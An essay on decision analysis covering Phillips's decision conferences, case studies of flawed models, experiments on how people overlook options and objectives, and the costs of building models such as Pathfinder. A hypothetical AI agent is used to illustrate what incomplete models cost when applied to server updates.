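Phillips began that case by interviewing managers separately, as any consultant of the time would have. He later worked mostly through decision conferences, where the people responsible for a problem meet to build the model together. Cameron Peterson, of the Washington firm Decisions and Designs, came upon the format in the 1970s, when the head of Westinghouse's elevator division brought about 20 managers to a workshop instead of a small team. LSE describes the conferences as working sessions of one to three days with no prepared presentations or fixed agendas. An impartial facilitator guides the discussion, while an analyst enters the group's judgements into a computer and shows the results on a screen.

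Many of these models contain no probabilities. The group scores each option from 0 to 100 on each objective, gives every objective a weight, and takes the weighted average. An objective's weight expresses how much the group cares about the difference between the worst and best options on that objective.

*Techniques and Tools Providing Strategic Decision Support* (Humphreys and Wisudha, 1990), a report for the US Army, reprints Phillips's account of a conference about shampoo. Head office had told a managing director that he spent too much on advertising, and he and his managers meant to use the conference to justify the spending. The facilitator asked what they would do with the money if they cut advertising. They proposed and scored six strategies, including a family shampoo and better distribution. After a day, they decided that the real problem was how to divide the budget between distribution,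 promotion and advertising. The next morning they built a new model with four strategies for distribution, three for promotion and five for advertising, which gave 60 combinations.

At about the current budget, the best combination in the model was to improve distribution, stop promotions and leave advertising alone. The group preferred to improve distribution, promote heavily and cut advertising, partly for reasons that were not in the model. An AI agent following this model would therefore have stopped the promotions, whereas the managers doubled the promotion budget.

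Robb Wilmot, Phillips's best-known client, went further and took only a plan in his head from the model. He ran International Computers Ltd (ICL), then Britain's largest computer company, and had to divide £200 million among alternatives to mainframe computers. A few days after a decision conference on the question, he came to LSE to keep exploring the model. Phillips typed in one changed assumption after another. When Wilmot disliked a result, they returned to the original model and tried something else. Suddenly Wilmot said, "OK, you can close the computer. Now I know what to do."

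Phillips never learned what Wilmot decided and writes that it doesn't matter. He supposes that Wilmot planned to commit the money in stages and let early research inform the later choices. Wilmot told him, "I get to try out the future before I have to live it," and this became Phillips's account of what decision models are for. He calls the model a "transitional object", meaning something anxious people can use to try out possible futures safely. Once they know how to proceed, they may throw it away.

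Nobody can check whether Wilmot's plan followed from the model. But ICL thought the conferences were worth paying for, since it signed a five-year agreement with LSE to develop them.

### Models that missed the problem

In the 1980s a large British organisation was considering a new factory and hired a decision analysis consultancy. The consultants interviewed key people, went away to build a model, and came back to present the best course of action. The client later told Phillips that the consultants had not tackled the underlying problem. Phillips brought the managers together to build another model, which compared building the new factory, refurbishing an existing one and changing nothing. Its weights depended on where the market for the organisation's main product was heading. After varying the weights, the group chose to refurbish, and the company soon did so.

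Phillips blames the consultants' way of working, which he compares to a doctor diagnosing a patient and prescribing a cure. But his account comes from a competitor's dissatisfied customer, and the second model had an advantage because the managers who built it had already learned a good deal from the first consultants' research.

Phillips also describes an error of his own. A healthcare company wanted to compare chemicals that make MRI scans clearer. Its experts agreed on the data for two favourable and six unfavourable effects, but couldn't agree on weights, because these depended on the patient's age and condition. Phillips asked them to imagine a typical patient. They set weights for that patient, then pointed out that the model wouldn't apply to all or even some of their own patients. He realised that he had borrowed the idea of a typical patient from his work for drug regulators, who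 decide for whole populations, whereas radiologists decide for one person at a time. The experts eventually described eight types of patient and agreed on separate weights for each.

A consultant who had started as a junior member of the Harvard team describes a case that ended worse. Ford's British company suspected that it had too many parts depots in south-east England and asked operational researchers from LSE for advice. They built a sophisticated transport model and calculated an "optimal" number of depots. Ford trusted the result and closed three of its seven. The remaining four couldn't cope, and trucks circled them waiting for space. The researchers had calculated each depot's capacity by multiplying its three dimensions, and any stock controller could have told them that a depot can't be filled completely.

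The consultant told this story in a talk long afterwards, apparently from memory. It concerns a transport model, with none of the probabilities and utilities of decision analysis, but a decision model can just as easily contain a wrong capacity figure.

The consultant lists six things a useful decision aid must do: address the decision-maker's real concerns, draw on all that person's knowledge, represent reality accurately, ask for inputs people can provide, produce output the decision-maker can use, and fit the institution. He considers an aid useless if it fails at any one of them. The first factory model didn't address the decision-maker's real concerns, and Ford's didn't represent reality accurately. Phillips's two signs might not have revealed Ford's error, because managers who trust a model and have no further ideas about it have no reason to keep working on it.

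### Whether unease is a good guide

It makes sense to rely on people's feelings because sensitivity analysis and the value of information cover only what is already in the model. The manufacturer's tree could not include the cost of a troubled launch until the managing director remembered the last one, and no calculation with the typical patient's weights would have shown that using a typical patient was a mistake. In both cases, somebody looked at the model and felt that something was missing.

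But unease can also go away for bad reasons. People get tired, or the model produces the answer they wanted. Wilmot discarded assumptions when he disliked their results, and an observer couldn't have told whether he was learning about the problem or choosing the inputs that suited him. Some clients will accept only one answer. The consultant who tells the Ford story recalls that the US Navy asked his company to "help" Congress choose between aircraft carriers and bombers. The Navy lost interest when he insisted on making the findings public whatever they were.

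Whether new intuitions arise may depend on who takes part and how well their company is doing. Research collected by Humphreys and Wisudha includes a comparison of 47 decision conferences, in which senior executives restructured their models about twice as often as general managers, who mostly kept their first structure and adjusted the scores and weights. In 12 of the conferences that were studied more closely, groups whose companies were in trouble considered fewer options and criteria than groups whose companies were doing well. General managers and groups from troubled companies may therefore run out of new ideas while their models still lack something important. Most of the 47 conferences came from one electronics company and one food company, and the researchers offer these findings only as working hypotheses.

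A group can also agree on a mistake. In 2009 a small team at the European Medicines Agency built a decision tree to compare approving H1N1 flu vaccines at the end of September, before trials were complete, with waiting until the end of October. The expected number of deaths and serious illnesses was 216,500 with early approval and 291,547 with the delay. Waiting was justified only if the probability of a moderate pandemic was above 0.84, and nobody at the first meeting thought it was that high. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic turned out to be fairly mild.

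Approving early may well have been right given what the team knew, and one mild pandemic doesn't prove that their probability was wrong. But their agreement wasn't independent evidence about the virus, because they had formed their expectations together by discussing the same past pandemics.

Phillips saw part of this problem from the start. *A theory of requisite decision models* lists three conditions that make a model more likely to be adequate: its builders hold a variety of views, they argue productively with one another, and the specialist provides a neutral setting. He would probably say that a stock controller in the room would have saved Ford's depots. He would also reject grading a model against the right answer, because he thinks his clients' problems don't have one.

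The first reply works if somebody in the organisation knows the missing fact and feels able to mention it. Schilling (2007), in *The contribution of socio-technical decision analysis to strategy development processes*, found weaknesses in how groups exchanged information in this kind of work and proposed bringing in outside experts. The second reply suits a question like Wilmot's, where much depended on what ICL wanted to become. It doesn't suit quantities that people can measure and get wrong, such as the capacity of a depot or the failure rate of an update, and a server agent's decision model consists largely of such quantities.

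### The case reports as evidence

Phillips chose which cases to report and judged the results himself, which is also the main weakness of other analysts' published cases. His reports are still useful for seeing where a new branch or option came from, and they are more believable because he describes his own mistakes. But they can't show whether the same managers would have reached the same decision after two days of talking without a model.

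The case reports also tend to end once the group agrees. From 2004, a British government committee consulted the public on what to do with radioactive waste, then built a model that compared nine options on 26 criteria. Deep disposal ranked first whichever group's weights the members used, and even when they replaced the experts' scores with ones less favourable to it. For the first time, all nine members agreed. One of them, a former chair of Greenpeace UK who had always opposed deep disposal, told Phillips that he had changed his mind "because all the other options are worse".

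The government accepted deep disposal in 2006. Phillips describes the committee's work as a "solid final success", and also reports that nobody had chosen a site 19 years later. The model was sufficient for the committee's task of recommending a method, but the country also needed a community willing to host the site.

Elsewhere, Phillips reports results that are hard to attribute to a model. Analysts helped with negotiations over safety standards for oil tankers in the late 1970s, and he notes that tanker spills fell from more than 750 in that decade to 17 in the 2020s. But the 2020s were only half over when he wrote, and shipping had changed in many other ways since the 1970s.

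A few doctoral researchers have studied this kind of work more systematically. Advocates of decision conferences say that building a model gives a group a shared understanding and a commitment to act. Wood (2004), in *A study of the perception of the impact of modeling*, noted that this claim had no empirical support and tested it with a survey and interviews. She found that shared understanding depended partly on whether participants followed the modelling, and that commitment depended heavily on what managers did after the conference. She concludes that, at most, a conference secured people's constructive involvement, gave them a strong case to which they had all contributed, and made them confident in the outcome. She also gives the facilitator a central role. If the facilitator accounts for much of the benefit, giving an AI agent a decision model alone will provide only part of it.

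People can be confident in a bad model. The same problem affects Schilling's more favourable finding that, in six case studies, participants perceived decision analysis as more effective than their existing decision processes on all eight dimensions measured. Participants are good judges of whether a meeting was useful, but they can't see how a different strategy would have turned out.

*Decision analysis in organisations* (Bond, 1999) is valuable because its six case studies ranged widely in success and included some that went badly. Bond attributes success to a joint effort by clients and consultants that suits both the social and the technical needs of the organisation. This explanation is hard to dispute or to test. His conditions for making the method last are more specific. An organisation must intend early on for it to last, define what it wants to keep, give it a stable place in its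 structure and have senior managers who believe in its value. Many of the company groups that disappeared seem to have lacked the last two.

### Using the same model again

Phillips writes that decision models are unique to the situation. His clients usually built one for a single choice or round of planning, and if it was good enough for that, it didn't matter that it would soon be out of date. It could matter for an AI agent, which might use the same model a thousand times.

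Suppose the owner and the engineer give the agent the tree they found requisite, in which a faulty update costs only $4,000 because someone on duty can reverse it. Another update with the same chance of a fault arrives at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody is on duty. A fault would now cost $40,000, and postponing would be cheaper by $1,000 on average. The agent still uses the $4,000 figure, calculates an expected cost of $200 for installing, and goes ahead. The engineer would have objected at once but is asleep, so the agent's designers would need another check to replace that objection.

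Some parts of a model transfer to other situations. In 2010 Phillips and two colleagues published a comparison of the harms of 20 recreational drugs in Britain on 16 criteria. Researchers later repeated the comparison for the European Union (Phillips was a co-author), Australia and New Zealand. They kept most of the criteria and about half or more of the drugs, but had to score the drugs and weight the criteria again. An agent's owner might similarly keep a decision tree's branches for years but still need new probabilities and costs for each server.

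Somebody also has to recognise which weights apply. The radiologists could use one set of criteria for all their patients, but they needed eight sets of weights, one for each of eight patient descriptions. A doctor can usually tell which description fits a patient, and can notice when none does.

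## Experiments on what people leave out of a model

The server tree's recommendation changed once the engineer mentioned that someone on duty could undo a bad installation. A solver compares only the options in the model, and only on the listed objectives.

Suppose the payment server can also undo a faulty update by itself, at any hour, which reduces the cost of an outage from $40,000 to $5,000. (Engineers call this a rollback, but it is unrelated to the rollback that solves a tree.) Installing with automatic rollback has an expected cost of 0.05 × $5,000 = $250, compared with $1,000 for postponing and $2,000 for an ordinary installation. The arithmetic in the original tree was correct, but the tree omitted this option, so an agent following it would cost its owner an expected $750 more than necessary per update, or $300,000 over 400 updates.

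The new option also changes which inputs matter. With two options, the owner and the engineer's disagreement over whether the probability of a fault was 0.02 or 0.05 mattered because the recommendation changed at 0.025. Installing with rollback beats postponing at any probability below 0.2, so they no longer need to resolve that disagreement. Knowing in advance whether the update is faulty would still cut the expected cost to $50, but it would now save $200 instead of $950.

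A missing objective can do as much harm as a missing option. Suppose the rollback restores the whole server to its earlier state, erasing any payments customers have made since the update. The tree counts only the costs of outages and breaches, so it still favours rollback. If the lost payments were worth more than $15,000 per fault, postponing would be cheaper.

Raiffa regretted neglecting these early steps in his textbook, and other textbooks neglect them too. *Can't See the Forest Because of the Decision Trees* argues that introductory operations research texts concentrate on the analytic side of decision analysis and ignore other key elements.

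### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment, which they had published in 1978, on whether people notice when branches are missing.

College students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 resulting trip delays each cause accounted for. The full tree had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a branch for all other problems. The 93 students who saw it put 7.8% of failures under "other".

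Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three causes, so "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The students attributed most of the missing failures to the causes still shown. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Share "other" should have had | Share it got |
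|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. A decision model with missing branches could therefore lead its user to underestimate the whole hazard as well as misjudge its causes.

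The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. But in their data, the mechanics did a little better than the students. Removing the three branches should have added 38 percentage points to the mechanics' "other" category, and it added about 15. It should have added 39 points for the students, and it added only 6. Experience seems to have helped, though the groups of mechanics were too small to show by how much.

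Participants could reasonably have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes. But a manager reviewing a consultant's model is likely to assume the same, so the result is no less worrying if this explains it.

Later researchers have studied a related effect called partition dependence, in which people's probabilities depend on how a list divides the possibilities. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated a set of 2003 experiments online with 603 Americans. They found the effect in several scenarios, but it was weaker than in the original, and they found no consistent support for it in one question and one whole study. People probably do rely on the branches they are shown, but the large gaps in the car experiment may not appear in other problems.

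Engineers can also miss a branch when they design a real system. A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical control cables were not kept apart. An analyst who gave each system a 0.01 chance of failing and treated the failures as independent would have put the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion. The multiplication is correct, but the model has no branch for a fire that reaches all the cables.

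Phillips relies on people feeling uneasy when a model lacks something, and these results cast some doubt on that. His groups had some advantages over the students, since they built the model themselves, knew the business and argued with one another. The car experiment doesn't test whether those advantages are enough for people to notice what is missing.

### Forgotten objectives

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) tested how well students choosing a business school or a summer internship could list their own objectives. Each student wrote down every objective that mattered, then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30, and finally marked which of the ticked items matched something they had already written down.

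In the first study, 62 full-time MBA students ticked an average of 13.6 objectives for choosing a school but had thought of only 6.0 themselves. When they ranked the objectives, 71% found that they had overlooked at least one of their top five.

Students might rank their own ideas higher out of pride, so in the second study Bond and colleagues had the 70 executive MBA students wait a week before ranking the ideas. The result was worse, with 35% having failed to list even their most important objective.

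In the third study, 28 first-year students who were still choosing a summer internship had a week to list their objectives for it, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. They listed an average of 6.8 objectives but later ticked 14.8. On a nine-point scale, they rated the importance of the forgotten objectives at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had remembered.

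To check whether students would rate any reasonable objective as important, the researchers added one that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the list. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not simply calling everything important.

A better objection is that the master lists overlap. The internship list included "Enhances my resume" and "Is at a well-recognized/respected company", and a student may want the second mainly for the sake of the first. Bond and colleagues chose not to separate ends from means in these studies. A decision model that scored both would partly count the same benefit twice, so a student who forgot half of the master list had not necessarily forgotten half of what a model needs. But the students were generous in matching their own words to the master list, which made their original lists look more complete than they were. One student matched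 "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

The participants in all three studies were students, but most of their choices weren't purely hypothetical. They had just chosen a school or were about to choose an internship, and they knew the subject well. The results can show that capable people forget objectives they care about, but they aren't a basis for estimating how often engineers would do the same when writing a model of a payment server.

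The nearest evidence from business comes from Seagate, a disk drive manufacturer that had bought about a dozen software companies and wanted to combine them. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and others, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 objectives. The average executive named 14 of these (36%), and only one mentioned any objective for society. The executives later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than the student studies, because the executives approved the list as a group, and a sales executive, for example, may never have thought of some of the objectives as their own.

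Bond and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not prove that forgetting objectives leads to worse choices. A student who forgets to list "is enjoyable" may still pick the same internship. The student may also remember the objective after meeting a miserable team at the interview, but an agent given the student's list would not have that chance.

### Too few options

Managers often don't look for many options. In *Why Decisions Fail*, Nutt draws on more than 400 decisions he studied over two decades, on matters such as new products, equipment, staffing and prices. He counts half of them as failures. He thinks one of the main causes is that managers commit to the first idea they come across and then struggle for years to rescue it. They pay for expensive evaluations of that idea but spend little on setting objectives or searching for other ideas.

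In one of his cases, an important customer complained to a vice president about late orders and claimed that companies with modern production planning never ran out of stock. The vice president asked the customer whom to hire, and the company hired that person the same day. The new manager got a generous budget and told everyone what to do, but the company kept running out of stock. It later turned out that orders were passing through unnecessary layers of management, which caused delays and errors.

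If these managers had built a decision model, it would probably have compared candidates for the job. Adding more candidates to the model wouldn't have helped, because the managers had misunderstood the cause of the problem.

The decisions Nutt studied come from real organisations, so they complement the student experiments. But they can't isolate the effect of narrow search. Managers who seize the first idea may also be short of time or bad at their jobs, and either could explain why their decisions fail more often.

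Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, ran five studies of how well people create options for important personal decisions and which prompts help them. In a follow-up, *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, Siebert (2016) found that experience and being prompted with their own objectives both helped people create options.

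In the server example, an engineer who thinks only about avoiding outages may suggest postponing the update. If somebody asks how to keep an outage short, automatic rollback is an obvious answer. But the method depends on a good list of objectives, and a person who forgets half of them also loses half of the prompts.

### How much prompting recovers

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help people remember more of their objectives. They first asked 94 students why they had missed so many of their objectives for choosing a poster. About half said they had focused too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The data from the earlier studies fitted both explanations, since people had listed too few objectives even in their best category and almost none in their worst.

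The researchers then tested six ways of asking people for more objectives. The 295 MBA students who took part had already listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. One group reviewed their lists and added anything they had missed. The other five groups first read that people typically list less than half of their important objectives and can usually think of more.

| Request | Average number added | Students who added any |
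|---|---|---|
| Review your list | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The most useful finding is that four out of five students added nothing when asked "have we missed anything?", the usual question at the end of a meeting. The warning alone raised the average number of additions fivefold. Higher targets raised it further, while the category headings gave no reliable advantage over the warning. The students rated their additions as highly as their original objectives, so the additions weren't just padding.

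Not every added objective fills a separate gap, though. In a smaller study, 20 doctoral students listed objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added to their lists with the help of category headings. They added 4.5 objectives on average, but these covered only 2.9 new items on the master list, about a quarter of the 12.3 they had missed at first.

Showing people examples helped less. In a study of 158 students choosing a business school, those who saw four sample objectives didn't list significantly more of their own than those who had no help. They also later recognised more missed objectives on the master list, 10.8 compared with 7.9. The samples may have fixed their attention on similar ideas. Bond and colleagues therefore advise people to write their own list first, try to double it, and then consult a checklist.

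A good checklist recovers more objectives than any of these prompts, but somebody has to write it. The experiments also can't show how many objectives a checklist omits, because they count only the ones on it. A language model could now draft a checklist quickly, but the owner would still have to judge whether it was good.

Asking several people separately also helps. The Seagate study includes a table of which executives mentioned which objectives, and Bond and colleagues' figures can be used to calculate how many a smaller group would have found. Two executives picked at random would together have named about 23 of the 39 objectives on average, three would have named 28, and six would have named 35, so three interviews seem well worth doing. But if all 12 executives forgot an objective, these figures overstate how complete a smaller group's list would be, because the 39 include only objectives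 that at least one of them mentioned.

### Models too large to check

A model that includes everything from a longer list needs many more numbers. A student who compares five internships on 15 objectives needs 75 scores and 15 weights. The number of probabilities can grow even faster. A yes-or-no event that depends on three other yes-or-no events needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Nobody is likely to think carefully about all of these numbers, and a reviewer can easily overlook a wrong one.

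Extra branches can also distort the probabilities. In the car experiment, students whose tree left out three of the six named causes attributed 77% of failures to the remaining three, which were the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% to those same three. If an analyst splits one hazard into five detailed branches and leaves another as a single branch, people may well give the first too much weight.

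The analyst should make a long list but keep the model short. For each item, the analyst can calculate how large its effect would have to be to change the choice. Installing with rollback is $750 cheaper on average than postponing, so an omitted problem that affects one installation in 100 would have to cost more than $75,000 each time to change the recommendation. A few annoyed customers won't cost that much, so the analyst can leave them out. Erased payments might change the recommendation, because every faulty update would erase some.

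This check can fail when an analyst dismisses many items one at a time. If eight omitted costs each added $100 to the average installation, together they would make postponing the better option. The analyst should add up the omissions before dropping them, and keep the list so the agent's owner can redo the sum when costs change.

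## Measured costs of building a model

### How probability tables grow

Even a model that leaves out everything too small to matter can need thousands of numbers. In an influence diagram, each chance node has a table with probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. (A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows point to it.) A node with *k* possible states, whose parents have *r*₁, *r*₂, … *r*ₙ states, needs

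(*k* − 1) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

probabilities. The first factor is *k* − 1 because the probabilities for each combination add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others.

The server tree used a single number, 0.05, for the chance of a faulty update. Suppose the engineer thinks it depends on the vendor (three vendors), the type of update (four types) and the operating system (two versions). The table now needs 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 probabilities. If the owner also wants to distinguish a minor fault from an outage, the node has three states and needs 48. If faults are also more likely when the server is busy, distinguishing busy, normal and quiet hours raises the total to 144.

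Analysts can shrink a table by assuming it follows a pattern. In the 1980s Max Henrion, a decision analyst at Carnegie Mellon University, worked with a plant pathologist on a 30-node influence diagram for deciding whether to treat sick apple trees with a fungicide. Henrion's *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* describes how a pattern called the noisy-OR would have saved much of the work. The noisy-OR assumes that each cause can produce an effect by itself, with a probability that doesn't depend on the other causes.

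One node in the diagram was late-season growth, which can result from late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn. The pathologist gave all eight probabilities in its table. With a noisy-OR, four would have been enough: 0.1 for growth without any of the three causes, and one probability for each cause alone, such as 0.6 for a warm autumn and 0.8 for late pruning. When both of these are present, the chance of no growth is 0.9 × (0.4/0.9) × (0.2/0.9) = 0.09, so the chance of growth is 0.91, close to the pathologist's 0.9. For a larger table, the same idea reduced 54 numbers to 10, with similar results. A noisy-OR assumes that each cause acts independently, so it would not suit an update that fails only on a busy server with an old operating system.

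### Pathfinder

Pathfinder was a program that helped pathologists identify diseases of the lymph nodes from what they saw under a microscope. It covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 microscopic features. General pathologists find these diseases hard to diagnose. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists had to change up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases.

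*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of Pathfinder and recorded how long each took to build. The simple version assumed that, for a given disease, seeing one feature makes no other feature more or less likely. This was wrong because in certain diseases, for example, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the nearby sinuses have been destroyed. The second version included such dependencies.

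| | Simple version | Version with dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features and diseases | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Building the network of dependencies | none | 35 hours |
| Giving probabilities | 40 hours | 39 hours |
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert gave | 16,620 | 13,736 |

Heckerman and Nathwani report that the first version took about 48 hours in total and the second about 85, although the itemized times for the second add up to 82. The second version contained more than four times as many probabilities, but the expert gave fewer than he had for the first, because software calculated 61,118 of them from his answers. The extra time therefore went into the structure. For both versions he gave a probability every nine or ten seconds on average, presumably because many answers were obvious, such as zero for a feature he had never seen in a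 disease.

The two versions shared a utility model, which took another 60 hours to build. It required a value for every pair of diseases, expressing how bad it is to have one and be diagnosed with the other. Sixty diseases make 3,600 pairs. Grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook reduced this to 1,296, and splitting the values into components, such as the harm of delaying treatment, made more than 80% of those unnecessary. The remaining 260 or so values still took longer to assess than all 16,620 probabilities. For each serious outcome, the expert had to imagine having the disease and state what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be rid of it.

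To find out whether the second version was worth the extra work, Heckerman and Nathwani calculated each version's inferential loss, which is the expected utility a patient loses by getting the program's diagnosis instead of the best available one. In the server example, if the best estimate of the fault probability is 0.02 but the agent's model contains 0.05, the agent postpones the update and the inferential loss is $200 each time. If the model contained 0.01, which is also wrong, the agent would correctly install the update, and the loss would be zero.

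The test used 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to the expert. A community pathologist entered the features she saw on the slides. The expert then gave his own probabilities for the diseases from her list alone, and these were the gold standard. The simple version led to the same diagnosis as the gold standard in 47 cases, and the second version did so in 50. The average loss was 340 micromorts for the simple version and 16 for the second, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expert valued a micromort at $20, so the improvement was worth about $6,000 a case. At $400 an hour for both builders together, the 40 extra hours cost $16,000, which the improvement would recover in three cases.

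This is a rare attempt to compare what a better model costs with what it is worth, but the $6,000 estimate is uncertain. The versions differed in only a few cases, and the losses varied so much that one case must account for at least nearly half of the simple version's total loss. Without that case, the estimated gain would fall by at least two-fifths. According to a statistical test, there would be an 8% chance of a more extreme difference if the two versions were equivalent.

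The larger problem is that one person, Nathwani, supplied the probabilities, the utilities and the gold standard. The test therefore measured how well each version reproduced his judgement, and it could not have revealed a mistake that he made in all three roles. Heckerman and Nathwani did not use the patients' true diseases as the standard because, in a separate study, the features that a non-specialist missed or misread caused so many errors that the two versions showed no difference by that standard. But patients care about the true disease, and if a model's users often enter the wrong observations, improving its probabilities may bring little benefit.

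The case-by-case analysis is more convincing. In 12 cases, Nathwani rated the second version's answer much higher than the first's, without knowing which was which. Modelling dependencies contributed to eight of these improvements. In five of the eight, the better structure helped indirectly, by making the questions more specific so that he could give better probabilities. For example, when asked about the colour of a cell, he no longer had to average in his head over the kinds of cell it could be.

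In three cases the simple version did better, once because of an inconsistency the builders had introduced. If a disease always destroys some tissue, the probability of seeing no destruction is zero, and the expert can skip every question that begins "if there is no destruction". If he later changes the zero to 0.02, he needs to answer those questions, but the software didn't prompt him to. Heckerman and Nathwani watched for such gaps and still made several of these errors while revising probabilities, before the finished system had gone through any long-term maintenance.

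Heckerman and colleagues also had to decide whose utilities to use. Patients differ in how they weigh a harsh treatment against the risk of leaving a cancer untreated, and asking each of them would have been slow and expensive. These preferences affected Pathfinder's recommended diagnoses but not its advice on what to look at next, so they proposed limiting the program to that advice and using one representative patient's utilities. An agent that has to choose an action can't avoid the problem this way.

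### The oesophageal cancer diagram

The Netherlands Cancer Institute chose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus with a standard protocol that considered only a few facts about each patient. In the 1990s, researchers from Utrecht University and two of the institute's cancer specialists began building an influence diagram to match the treatment to the patient more closely. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) describe the diagram in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*. It had one decision node, over 70 chance nodes and almost 3,000 probabilities. Building its structure took about two years, with a two-hour interview every two or three weeks.

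Finding the probabilities was harder. The disease is uncommon in the Netherlands, so there were too few patient records, and hardly anything in the medical literature was usable. A paper might report that 70% of patients with the disease smoke, for example, when the diagram needed the probability that a smoker develops it. The researchers had to ask the two specialists, and spent over a year, on and off, trying standard methods that failed:

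- When the specialists marked several probabilities on one line running from 0 to 100, they tended to space the marks attractively.
- When asked to imagine 100 patients with a rare combination of features, they couldn't picture them.
- Choosing between lotteries, the classic method in decision analysis, took too long and often involved situations that they found unethical or hard to imagine.

In the method that finally worked, the researchers wrote each question in plain medical language, without mathematical notation, and printed a vertical scale beside it with both numbers and words, such as 85 and "probable". They put related questions side by side and told the specialists that rough answers would do for now. The specialists could answer by comparison, saying for instance that patients with ulcerating tumours were 10% worse off than similar patients with another type. With this method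 they gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour.

*Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) reports that it took five interviews of about two hours each to obtain the 900 probabilities in the part of the diagram that determines how far the cancer has spread. This averages 90 probabilities an hour, including those the researchers calculated from comparisons, but it leaves out the researchers' work outside the interviews. They spent about ten hours preparing for each interview and two to five hours processing the answers from it, a total of 60 to 75 hours, while the specialists spent ten.

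Both papers call the probabilities the major obstacle, and the 2002 paper describes the structure as relatively straightforward. The hours give a different picture.

| Model | Expert time on structure | Expert time on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder, with dependencies | 43 hours | 39 hours |
| Oesophageal cancer, 1999 account | roughly 70 to 100 hours | about 10 hours for 40 of the 70 nodes, after a year of failed attempts |
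| Oesophageal cancer, 2002 account | 22 to 44 hours | the same |
| Hepar II | about 50 hours | none: calculated from patient records |

(The 1999 range is a calculation from the frequency of the interviews; the later paper mentions only 11 interviews of two to four hours. Hepar II is a 70-variable Bayesian network for liver disease, which Onisko and Druzdzel describe in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024).)

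Once the Utrecht team had a workable method, the specialists needed less time for the probabilities than for the structure. Even at 90 probabilities an hour, all 3,000 would have taken them only about 33 hours. The team was right that the probabilities had held the project up, but it had made no progress on them for a year largely because of how it had asked for them. Language models may now greatly reduce the effort of asking for probabilities, which would leave structure as the larger share of the experts' work.

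Because fast answers may be poor, the researchers compared them with the patient records they had. They could check 368 of the 900 probabilities, and 68% of those were statistically compatible with the records. This is a weak test because the records were sparse, which made the range of compatible values 0.25 wide on average.

The researchers also tested whether the network could identify the stage of a patient's cancer. In the 1999 paper it was right for 94 of 155 patients (61%). In the 2002 paper it was right for only 80 of 156 (51%) at first, and then for 132 (85%). The improvement came from correcting errors in the patient records, adding three missing variables for diagnostic tests, and entering some facts that had been left out, not from better probabilities. Since the researchers found these problems by studying the same 156 patients, 85% is probably too optimistic for new patients.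 They did not test in either paper whether the diagram would choose better treatments than the protocol.

### Deciding which numbers deserve more work

Builders can save much of this effort by finding out which numbers affect the choice. In the original two-option server tree, the owner might know only that the probability of a fault is between 0.01 and 0.10 and that an outage would cost between $30,000 and $60,000.

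If only the probability of a fault varies, the expected cost of installing an update ranges from $400 to $4,000. Postponing costs $1,000, so installing is cheaper when the probability is below 0.025, and a better estimate could change the choice. If only the cost of an outage varies, the expected cost of installing ranges from $1,500 to $3,000. Postponing is cheaper throughout that range, so the owner can keep the rough figure of $40,000 for an outage and spend the time on the vendor's history of faulty updates. If that history showed a fault rate of 0.01, the agent would save $600 on each update by installing it, or $240,000 over 400 updates.

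The owner should repeat the analysis after improving an estimate. Suppose the vendor's history gives a fault probability of 0.03. If an outage costs $40,000, installing costs $1,200 and postponing is still better. If an outage costs $30,000, installing costs $900 and becomes the better choice. The cost of an outage now determines which option is better, although it made no difference before.

Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, turn this into a procedure for large Bayesian networks:

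1. Experts give a quick estimate of every probability, with a generous range around it.
2. The builders vary each estimate, and each pair of estimates, within those ranges and note which ones noticeably change the results.
3. For each of these, they ask whether any better source exists, such as further data or a panel of experts.
4. They improve the estimates for which the benefit justifies the cost, and start again.

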